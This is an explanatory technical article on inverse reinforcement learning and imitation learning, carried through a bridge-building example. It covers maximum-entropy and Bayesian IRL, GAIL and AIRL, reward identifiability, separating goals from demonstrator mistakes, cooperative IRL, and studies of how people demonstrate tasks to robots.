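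The size of the weights reflects how consistent the builder is. Doubling both would keep the same ranking but raise the predicted share of A from 70% to 91%. What the learner does with the weights matters too. If it chooses builds at random with the fitted probabilities, it will collapse one time in ten, as the builder did. If it simply maximises the inferred reward, it will build A every time and outperform the builder. This is how IRL can improve on a demonstrator, provided the weights have captured the goal. (The next section repeats the exercise with a novice.)

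With more features and more trajectories, there is no such shortcut, so the program adjusts the weights gradually to make the demonstrations more probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is w·f̄ − log Z(w), where f̄ is their average feature list. Its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

f̄ − E[f(τ)],

the demonstrated features minus those the current weights predict. Starting from weights of zero, all three builds are equally likely, so the prediction is 0.67 completions and 3 blocks. The gradient is then (0.9 − 0.67, 3.2 − 3), or (+0.23, +0.20). Both weights rise, even the one for blocks, because finished bridges contain more blocks than a collapse does. After a step of half that size, the prediction is 0.75 completions and 3.33 blocks. That is more blocks than the builder used, so the weight for blocks starts to fall. For predictable surroundings, the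 problem has no false peaks, and repeated small steps lead to +3.20 and −0.63.

This formula is only an approximation when actions have random results. A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, measures the uncertainty of each choice given only what the demonstrator could have known at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

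Ziebart and colleagues tested their original method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They treated the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips kept for testing, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took. Predicting the fastest route gave 72%, and the best competing IRL method gave 78%. Inferring the drivers' preferences improved the predictions, but the choice of IRL method made little difference on this measure.

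*Bayesian IRL* assigns a probability to each candidate reward instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calculates these probabilities by combining prior beliefs about the reward with the evidence from the demonstrator's actions. Ten builds can leave the result quite uncertain. An alternative reward that gives 1.50 for completion and ignores the number of blocks makes A and B equally likely, at 45% each. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the ten recorded builds are only about 4.4 times as probable with the fitted reward as with this alternative. If the two rewards seemed equally plausible beforehand, there would still be a 19% chance that the builder didn't care about the number of blocks. A hundred builds in the same proportions would reduce that chance to less than one in a million.

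Ramachandran and Amir's original model applies the exponential rule to each action rather than to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues object that a route's probability then depends on where paths branch. In their example, three routes are equally good, but one separates from the other two at the first junction. The action-based model gives that route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while maximum entropy gives all three the same probability.

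### The cost of solving the task again and again

To compute E[f(τ)], the program needs to predict how someone with the current weights would behave. It can list every possibility when there are only three builds, but 20 possible placements at each of ten steps give about 10 trillion sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route by working backwards and forwards through the road network one step at a time, but their method requires a complete map of the states and of what each action does. Without such a map, the learner has to discover good behaviour by practice, which is reinforcement learning.

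The result is one loop inside another, where the inner loop must learn a new policy each time the outer loop changes the reward. Abbeel and Ng used 30 rounds in their driving simulation. Repeating the 40,000 practice episodes of Vallat and colleagues for each of 30 rewards would take 1.2 million episodes.

In Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, the learner no longer has to finish one policy before revising the reward. After each small improvement to the policy, the program updates a neural network that represents the reward. (The network outputs a cost, which is a negative reward.) It estimates the troublesome sum Z from M trajectories that the policy has produced so far:

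Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ),

where r(τⱼ) is the current reward for a sampled trajectory and q(τⱼ) is how likely the policy was to produce it. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the policy produces some trajectories more often than others. The estimate is most accurate when the samples come mainly from trajectories with a high reward, which are the ones an improving policy produces more and more often.

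Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on PR2, a real two-armed robot. They gave 25 to 30 demonstrations per task by moving the robot's arm by hand. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. Their hand-written cost function had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. With guided cost learning, the robot succeeded every time, while an earlier IRL method with a fixed set of practice samples never did. They could also use the inferred reward to train new policies for other positions in the rack, again with 100% success.

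Pouring almonds into a cup was harder. The policy that the robot learned alongside the reward succeeded 85% of the time on new cup positions, but when Finn and colleagues trained a new policy on the same reward, it succeeded 34% of the time. They concluded that the reward explained the demonstrations only locally, and that the policy was sometimes worth keeping when the reward wasn't. For complex movements, the reward from guided cost learning may transfer less well than the policy.

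### A game against a discriminator

If the aim is only to behave like the demonstrator, the reward may be an unnecessary detour. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that running IRL with no restriction on the reward, and then reinforcement learning on the result, leads to a policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does. Their method, known as GAIL, aims for those frequencies directly. It can't match them exactly, because a few recordings omit most of the pairs a good policy might visit. A neural network called a *discriminator* therefore judges how similar the two sets of behaviour are:

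1. The current policy attempts the task, and the program records its state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator trains to tell these pairs from the demonstrator's. Its output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement-learning step, with −log D(s, a) as its reward.
4. The process repeats with the updated policy.

If the learner makes a certain placement three times as often as the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. A placement that the demonstrator makes three times as often as the learner gets D = 0.25 and a reward of 1.39. The learner therefore shifts from the overused placement to the underused one, and the discriminator has to retrain on the new behaviour.

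If GAIL's training converges perfectly, the discriminator D cannot distinguish the learner from the demonstrator. D is then 0.5 for every state-action pair, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey, points out, and the reward is 0.69 whatever the learner does. A new agent trained on that final reward would receive the same reward for a heap of blocks as for a bridge. GAIL therefore returns a policy but no usable reward, which is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify it as IRL.

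Fu, Luo and Levine changed the discriminator so that a reward survives the game. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the method known as AIRL, the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the learner's own known probability of taking the action, and only f has to be learned. At the end of the game D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now means that exp(f) equals π(a|s). The function f therefore still ranks the actions, even though the discriminator can no longer separate learner from demonstrator.

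A score that ranks actions may still be tied to the circumstances in which they worked. AIRL therefore splits it into

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The h terms can absorb credit for moving towards a good position, and g is left to represent the reward for being in a state. Fu and colleagues proved that g matches the true reward, apart from a constant, if that reward depends only on the state, actions have predictable results and the possible moves between states meet a further technical condition. In one experiment, they inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. The inferred reward taught the altered robot to move forward, though less well than the true reward did. A version whose reward could also depend on the action failed.

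GAIL and AIRL need little computation for each reward update, but they still need a lot of practice. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL needed about as much as it had taken to train the demonstrators by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy and colleagues reduced the practice needed by starting some attempts from states in the demonstrations. A bridge-builder could begin with the demonstrator's half-finished bridge and learn how to complete it before learning how to start. It would then not have to find a whole sequence of good placements by chance. Swamy and colleagues proved that this can reduce the amount of practice by a factor exponential in the length of the task. Starting only from demonstrated states can bring compounding errors back, so their practical method also starts some attempts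 from the task's usual starting point.

Such restarts are easy in a simulator but often impractical with a real robot. They also depend on the demonstrator having reached useful states. If the arch always fell at the second block, the recordings would contain no half-finished arch to start from.

### When inferring a reward beats copying

The main advantage of IRL over cloning comes from letting the learner practise. Most IRL methods compare the learner's own trajectories with the demonstrator's, so they can detect when the learner has drifted from the demonstrated behaviour.

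Swamy and colleagues had made this precise in *Of Moments and Matching* (2021). A "moment" is an average, such as the average number of blocks per attempt. Suppose the learner practises until its average score per step is within ε of the demonstrator's under every reward it considers possible. Over T steps, its total then falls short by at most εT, because ε already includes the effects of the learner's mistakes. The corresponding bound for cloning grows with εT², like Ross and Bagnell's. However, ε measures different things in the two cases, and either error may be harder to reduce.

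Practice helps less in the favourable cases that Foster and colleagues identified, where a longer task doesn't make a clone perform worse. It helps more when the robot can't copy the person exactly, perhaps because its hand is clumsier or its camera sees less. Some mistakes are then unavoidable, and the robot has to learn which are harmless.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, 2025) proves that IRL methods with efficient, local practice can still avoid compounding errors in this situation if the available policies meet certain conditions. It also finds that practising only from the demonstrator's states has a drawback. If the demonstrator can walk a tightrope and the learner can't, the learner gains little from starting halfway along the rope. The learner should also practise from states that a good policy within its own abilities would reach.

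Inferring a reward from recordings alone doesn't give the same protection, as Simchowitz and colleagues showed for unstable systems. An accurate model or simulator can replace real-world practice, which helps with bridge-building because one already exists.

IRL may also need fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 regions and gave a few of them a reward. Their algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. But it had to estimate only 64 weights and was given an exact model of how the grid worked. The simplest copying method moved at random in any state where it had no demonstrated action to copy, so a modern neural network would have been a stronger competitor.

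Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with a neural-network clone on nine simulated control tasks. GAIL usually reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. The difference was largest on a humanoid robot, where cloning never got above 60% and GAIL matched the demonstrator with every dataset size. On Reacher, a simulated arm that moves to a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The clone was at a slight disadvantage because it trained on 70% of each dataset and kept the rest for validation. The demonstrators in this comparison and the grid experiment were computer policies trained or calculated from the true reward, so neither result shows how the methods compare on demonstrations from real people, who hesitate and make mistakes.

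Cloning is still better when demonstrations are plentiful, practice is dangerous or expensive, and the learner will work in the same conditions as the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon suggested starting GAIL from a cloned policy, which would reduce the practice it needs.

An inferred reward should have its clearest advantage when conditions change, but the evidence is mixed. It helped the robot with two disabled legs and the one placing plates, but worked poorly for pouring. The three-build example shows how such a failure can arise even when the weights fit the demonstrations perfectly. Completion adds 3.20 and each block subtracts 0.63, so a bridge of six blocks scores −0.56, just above the −0.63 for a collapse after one block. A bridge of seven blocks scores −1.19. If the gap widened until the shortest possible bridge needed seven blocks, an agent that maximised this reward would let the first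 block fall instead of building the bridge.

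## What demonstrations leave undecided: the reward and the demonstrator's mistakes

An inferred reward can fail in new conditions because several rewards can explain the same behaviour, even when the demonstrator never makes a mistake. When the demonstrator does make mistakes, the learner may also take them for things the person wanted. More recordings of the same kind solve neither problem, and the remedies for one don't work for the other.

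### Many rewards fit a perfect demonstrator

Even unlimited recordings of a demonstrator who always acts optimally don't determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits them, and so does the true reward multiplied by any positive number. A builder who earns 10 for a bridge and loses 1 per block should act like one who earns 100 and loses 10. Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task that never ends. But a bridge-building attempt ends when the bridge stands or falls, so a bonus at every step favours longer attempts.

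*Potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is a less obvious change that leaves the best policy alone. It turns a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, gives every state a number of its own (zero for states that end the task). Let γ be 0.9, and give one particular half-finished arch a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. The placement that produces the half-finished arch then earns an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the following placement loses 5. That loss comes one step later, so it counts as 4.5, and the two cancel. Every attempt that starts from an empty grid keeps its original total. The h terms in AIRL, the adversarial method that aims for a reusable reward, have exactly this form.

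*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which rewards fit the demonstrations under different assumptions about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, any reward fits as long as it makes the same actions best. If the demonstrator sometimes errs but chooses better actions more often, following a known exponential rule, the frequency of each choice also shows how much better one action is than another. This rules out rescaled versions of the reward but not shaped ones.

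A reward function also still fits the demonstrations if reward is moved between the possible results of a single action, provided the average stays the same. If a placement holds 80% of the time and slips 20%, a reward of 10 for holding and 0 for slipping averages 8. So does a reward of 7.5 for holding and 10 for slipping, even though it rewards slipping more.

The freedom that shaping leaves is easy to count. With 100 states and 20 possible placements in each, a reward for every state and action consists of 2,000 numbers. The demonstrator's policy gives 20 probabilities per state, but these must add up to 1, so it supplies only 19 independent facts per state, or 1,900 in all. One number per state stays free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that these free numbers are the values of the states. Choose any value v(s) for each state,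 and exactly one reward,

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

makes the observed policy π optimal and gives the states those values. Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sum runs over all next states, and λ sets how much the demonstrator's choices vary. A person may choose a placement because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads somewhere good, and the choice alone doesn't separate the two.

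This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only to reproduce the behaviour. Apart from degenerate cases such as the zero reward, all the rewards that fit have the same best policy in the conditions where the demonstrator worked, so an agent can learn the behaviour by training on any of them.

### When an inferred reward survives new conditions

The half-finished arch shows how a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful. Suppose the inferred reward depends only on the state and the action. The agent then gets the bonus of 4.5 for one particular placement, regardless of what follows. If the blocks are now made slippery, so that this placement brings the structure down and ends the attempt, the agent still collects the 4.5 but never reaches the step that would have cancelled it. If a finished bridge is worth 1 and a collapse carries no penalty, the best policy under this reward is to knock the structure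 down.

A reward that also depends on the next state avoids this failure, because shaping then cancels out however the blocks behave. But it allows reward to be shifted from one result of an action to another. If worn blocks make the placement above hold only 20% of the time, its average reward is 2 under the first reward and 9.5 under the one that favours slipping. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new conditions change what an action does, the original demonstrations put no limit on the action's average reward. Their result covers moves from a simulator to a real robot, where the physics always differs slightly. The proof also allows the reward to be any function. Requiring a weighted sum of six features, as on the bridge task, removes many of the bad alternatives, because a collapse must then have the same weight everywhere.

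Another remedy is to watch demonstrators pursue the same goal in different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that two sets of conditions can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. The two demonstrators must share a reward but differ in how much they discount the future or in what their actions do. They must also differ enough, because, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same alternative reward.

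For tasks of fixed length, Cao and colleagues found conditions under which demonstrations in a single environment are enough to identify the reward, because a person near the end chooses differently from one with plenty of time left. The conditions require every state to be reachable after the same number of steps, so bridge-building doesn't meet them, since each placement either adds a block or ends the attempt.

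These results assume perfect knowledge of the demonstrators' policies, which no finite set of recordings provides. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much this matters with a two-state example, where the true reward is 1 for being in the good state. In the first environment, both actions lead to the bad state 75% of the time. In the second, they lead there 25% of the time, except that one action is very slightly worse when the agent is already in the bad state. The two environments differ enough to satisfy the theory. But the demonstrators' choices have almost no effect in either, so a reward with its sign reversed explains those choices nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where an agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the reversed reward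 learns to leave it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees. For a reward learned from two demonstrators, they prove that

error in new conditions ≤ C × (error in explaining the demonstrations) / sin²(θ/2),

where C is a constant that depends on the task. Reducing θ from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 90 times as large. With one demonstrator, they can guarantee transfer only to similar conditions. The constant can be enormous, because under the usual entropy assumption it grows exponentially with how far ahead the demonstrator looks, so the theorem is more useful for choosing demonstrations than for predicting errors.

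They tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra square. One simulated demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the inferred reward then worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid with altered controls.

For the arch, this suggests recording the same builder with rough blocks and with smooth ones, rather than twice as many builds with the same blocks. Switching to comparisons wouldn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete attempts from the usual start, the kind El Amrani collected, also leave shaping undecided. In theory, comparing fragments of every length would resolve this, but only with unlimited answers from raters whose mistakes follow the assumed exponential rule exactly.

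### A novice who seems to dislike bridges

Recording a builder with two kinds of block helps only if the builder knows how each kind behaves. Suppose a novice tries the narrow gap from the three-build example and produces the short bridge twice, the longer bridge once and a collapse seven times. The maximum-entropy calculation works as before. Builds A and B differ by two blocks:

ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693 = (3 − 5) × w_blocks, so w_blocks = −0.35.

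A and C differ by one completion and two blocks:

ln(0.2/0.7) = −1.253 = w_completed + 2 × w_blocks, so w_completed = −1.253 + 0.693 = −0.56.

The program concludes that the novice slightly dislikes finished bridges. The scores that follow from the two sets of weights are:

| Build | Skilled builder: attempts | Skilled builder: inferred score | Novice: attempts | Novice: inferred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
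| A: short bridge | 7 | 1.32 | 2 | −1.60 |
| B: longer bridge | 2 | 0.07 | 1 | −2.29 |
| C: collapse | 1 | −0.63 | 7 | −0.35 |

An agent that maximises the reward inferred from the novice will let the first block fall every time, whereas the novice finished three bridges in ten, as would a perfect clone. In this small example, the build with the highest inferred reward is always the one the person produced most often, so the IRL agent always does what its demonstrator usually did, whether that was finishing the bridge or failing. Recording a thousand attempts in the same proportions would only reduce the uncertainty in the inferred reward.

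The arithmetic is right, but the formula wrongly assumes that the novice knowingly chose among the three builds, so it counts seven collapses as seven decisions to have a collapse. The novice actually chose placements, and probably expected them to hold. The formula allows for occasional mistakes, but not for a builder who fails most of the time. With a demonstrator like El Amrani's untrained person, who misjudges friction, the need for good demonstrations is therefore greater for IRL than for cloning.

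### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

It seems obvious that the novice wants the bridge to stand. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching could establish this without further assumptions. Their argument runs:

1. What a person does depends on a reward and on a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and slips.
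2. With a suitable planner, any reward can explain any behaviour.
3. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.
4. Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones.

So a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them.

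Step 2 follows from considering a planner that ignores the reward and always does what the person did. Such a planner is consistent with any reward, even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. New conditions helped with a perfect demonstrator, but they don't help here because an unrestricted planner can make different mistakes in each. Caution doesn't help much either, because for any policy the learner adopts, there is some reward under which the policy falls short by at least half the worst possible amount.

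Steps 3 and 4 measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One absurd explanation is that the novice wants nothing and places blocks out of habit. Another is that the novice values each placement for its own sake and never looks ahead. A third is that the novice hates all those placements and always picks the most hateful. Each needs only a few more lines of code than a plain description of the behaviour, and any explanation that reproduces the behaviour must contain at least that much information. A builder who wants bridges and plans well also acts exactly like one who wants collapses and plans as badly as possible. Describing the second builder instead of the first takes two sign changes, one in the reward and one in the planning, which add almost nothing to the program's length.

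These steps depend on the programming language. Someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol, but in ordinary languages the extra code is short. Step 5 is less secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that human biases are intricate. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The case against simplicity doesn't need step 5, though. Step 4 is enough to show that simplicity won't ensure that a learner can tell a goal from its opposite, and a learner that can't may do the worst possible thing.

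People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so the argument doesn't show that inferring goals is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this agreement that people must share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. On the bridge task, one such assumption would be that a person asked to build a bridge wants it to stand. Hardly anyone would object, and it fixes the sign of the most important weight. But it comes from the instructions rather than the recordings, so IRL is left to infer only finer preferences, such as how much an extra block matters.

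Speech is another source of evidence. If asked about the collapses, the novice would probably say they were accidents. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is another kind of behaviour, so the learner can interpret it only by making the reasonable assumption that people mostly know what they want and say it truthfully.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice holding a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If her reasoning were a readable computer program, its steps might show which goal she had, provided its labels meant what they seemed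 to mean.

The remaining reply is that human error has structure. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Nobody would infer that the student wanted to lose sleep and then be late, because people are known to underestimate how long work takes. Shah and colleagues suggest three assumptions that could rule out the absurd explanations:

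- people plan in the same way on similar tasks
- they come close to doing the best they can
- the learner knows what they want on some tasks

The second doesn't suit a builder whose arches fall seven times in ten. The third is more promising for the arch because a researcher can tell the builder what to make.

### Building mistakes into the model of the demonstrator

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the usual models of how people act are wrong in most applications. Researchers have tried to improve these models by hand-coding known human failings and by learning the failings from data.

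The standard model that allows mistakes is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which

π(a|s) is proportional to exp(β A(s, a)).

A(s, a) is the *advantage* of an action, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the best. The formula used for the three builds is a version of this for whole trajectories, with β fixed at 1. Lowering β allows for more mistakes, but it doesn't correct the weight on completion inferred from the novice's demonstrations. With β at 0.5 that weight becomes −1.12 instead of −0.56, because it takes larger differences in reward to produce the same frequencies, and no positive β changes its sign. The model treats errors as random noise around the best choice, so it can't represent someone who makes the same misjudgement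 most of the time.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a model that is better suited to misjudged friction. It assumes that people act sensibly given their beliefs, but that their beliefs about what their actions do may be false. Suppose a program could tell that six of the novice's seven collapses were attempts at the short bridge that slipped. The intended builds would then be A eight times, B once and C once. The same arithmetic gives a weight of +4.16 on completion and −1.04 on each block, so the novice now seems to strongly prefer short bridges.

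To find out what a person believes, Reddy and colleagues first record the person on tasks where the goal is known. Their program looks for rules of motion under which the recorded actions would have been nearly optimal. It then keeps those rules fixed while it infers the person's reward on a new task.

One task is not enough for the first step, because the program could explain all the person's actions by supposing that they expect every action to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out. It also helps to assume that the effect the person expects from each button is one that some button really has, even if it is a different one.

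They tested the method on a simulated user who moved around a 49-square grid with scrambled controls, so that pressing "left", for example, could move the user down. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which assumed that the user knew the controls, failed to learn the right rewards. The same algorithm succeeded once it was given the user's beliefs. Inferring the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

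Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, and a program inferred this slower speed from their play. It then worked out where each player was trying to go and chose thrusters that would take the craft there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully much more often. They also agreed more strongly that their intended actions were carried out (5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.75 without help). This is good evidence that false beliefs explain real people's errors, but the study used those beliefs to assist the players, not to infer an unknown reward.

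A program could apply the same method to the arch. It would record someone building a few narrow bridges on request, estimate how much friction that person expects, and use the estimate to interpret the wide arch. Friction is a single number, which makes it easier to estimate. But Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's beliefs stay the same, and they gave their players 9 to 18 practice rounds first. A beginner who watches several arches slide apart will probably change their mind about friction during the recordings.

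Shah and colleagues tried not to assume a particular kind of error. They trained a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner, predicting the actions a person would take given a description of the task and a reward. In one version, the network first learned from tasks with known rewards, and was then used to find the rewards that best explained behaviour on the other tasks. In another, the planner and the rewards were learned together, with the planner kept close to optimal. The demonstrators were simulated and had human-like faults, such as giving in to a nearby temptation, ignoring distant rewards or underestimating the chance of slipping.

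Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, which reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Even when some rewards were known, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better than the learned one. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human bias.

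A demonstrator's mistakes can help reveal what they want if the learner models those mistakes correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. Similarly, a cautious builder who always chooses the safest bridge may reveal less about what they want than an overconfident one, if the learner knows about the overconfidence.

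### How much a slightly wrong model matters

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a very mild departure from the assumed model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. They analysed how far the demonstrator's behaviour can depart from the model before that error passes a given level.

The ambiguity that is harmless with a perfect demonstrator helps explain this. Suppose a person discounts the future at 0.9 per step, but the program assumes 0.95. Two rewards that differ only by shaping at 0.9 lead this person to behave identically, so the program must give the same answer for both. At 0.95 the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the two rewards can call for quite different behaviour. When they do, that answer must be wrong for at least one of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification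 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the three standard models (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy) all have this weakness when the program uses the wrong discount factor. They have a similar weakness when its model of what actions do is wrong.

A builder with false beliefs about friction creates the second kind of error, because the program interprets each placement as if the builder had chosen it using the simulator's physics. These theorems show that some rewards will go badly wrong, but the six bridge weights are not necessarily among them. Ordinary IRL did fail in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, where scrambled controls created an extreme version of the same error.

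### Demonstrating in order to teach

An expert who knows that a robot is learning from them may not behave as IRL assumes, even if the expert's beliefs are accurate. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is and what happens if the pot stays on the heat too long. The aim differs from that of IRL too, because the robot should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

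"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes teaching a robot as a two-player game in which both players have the same reward, but only the human knows it at the start. In one example, a person makes two items from any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would infer a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 by making one of each but gains 4.1 from the robot's work. The best teacher makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

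Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a person guiding a robot around a grid with several rewarding areas. An expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots using maximum-entropy IRL inferred the reward more accurately from the instructive demonstrations and earned more by acting on it. They learned best when they were set to treat the demonstrator as fairly reliable but not perfect.

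The simulated teacher knew the true reward and how the robot would learn from the demonstrations. A real person would have to think about both the task and the learner, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* objects that simply doing the task well may be easier. Deliberate teaching can also mislead a robot that expects ordinary demonstrations. If a teacher lets a bad arch fall as a warning, the robot will count the fall as something the teacher wanted, just as it did with the novice.

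Someone who can't build a wide arch, though, may find teaching the task easier than doing it. The person could build two sound bridges over a narrow gap to show which features matter, then let the robot learn by practice how to build the wide arch.

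## What makes a task hard to demonstrate

El Amrani's second premise is that an untrained person can hardly build a wide arch in simulation, because friction and stability are hard to judge there. Studies of people teaching robots have found several other reasons why demonstrations fail, and the remedies differ. A demonstrator needs to:

- operate the interface well enough to make the robot do what they intend
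- know a sequence of actions that works
- divide a long task into parts that the robot can reuse
- act in a way that the learning program can pick up from a limited number of examples

A person can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a stonemason might know exactly how to build an arch but be very bad at using a joystick.

### Operating the interface

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of demonstrating tasks to the same robot arm. In *kinesthetic teaching*, the person moves the arm by hand. In *teleoperation*, the person controls the arm without touching it, here with a joystick or with hand gestures tracked by a sensor. Eight people aged 24 to 40 took part. Seven had never controlled a robot by gesture, and five had never guided one by hand.

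The participants taught the robot to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable at least twice around a fixture. The researchers first asked them to do each task with one of their own hands, so they knew what it involved. Each task had two or three versions, for a total of 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times. Replaying a demonstration tests whether the recorded movement works again in the same conditions, but not whether a learner could adapt it to new ones. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded, with the average length of a demonstration in brackets.

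| Way of demonstrating | Peg | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinesthetic teaching | 88% (17 s) | 83% (20 s) | 58% (24 s) |
| Joystick | 99% (26 s) | 80% (39 s) | 53% (65 s) |
| Hand gestures | 93% (38 s) | 72% (42 s) | 49% (75 s) |

Most failures came from clumsy manipulation rather than from misunderstanding the goal. Grasps slipped, the probe missed its target or the wrapping was incomplete. The joystick worked best for the peg task, which mainly requires moving straight down. It was slow when the gripper also had to turn, because users had to split one movement into separate shifts and rotations and sometimes think about which button to press. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the mental demand of the joystick at 3.9 and that of kinesthetic teaching at 1.7.

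But the interface explains only part of the difficulty. When people moved the arm directly, 42% of the cable replays still failed, only 9 percentage points fewer than with gestures. Vanc and colleagues suggest that planning also mattered. An arm position that suits the current movement can leave the robot badly placed for the next one, and successful demonstrators seemed to plan the whole task before they moved. With only eight participants, the smaller differences between interfaces may be due to chance.

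A better display can help novices without extra practice. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), 18 novices and 4 experts steered a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. Novices who saw the hand's real shape succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts. Those who saw it as a set of points, with the thumb and index finger emphasised, succeeded in 441 of 600.

Another approach is to record people doing a task with their own hands, so that they don't have to control a robot. *Hand2Robot* (2026) describes a system that converts these recordings into robot movements and images. It compares policies trained on the recordings with policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations by people who had practised with each device for 15 minutes. The paper recommends conversion over asking a lay user "to learn to drive a robot".

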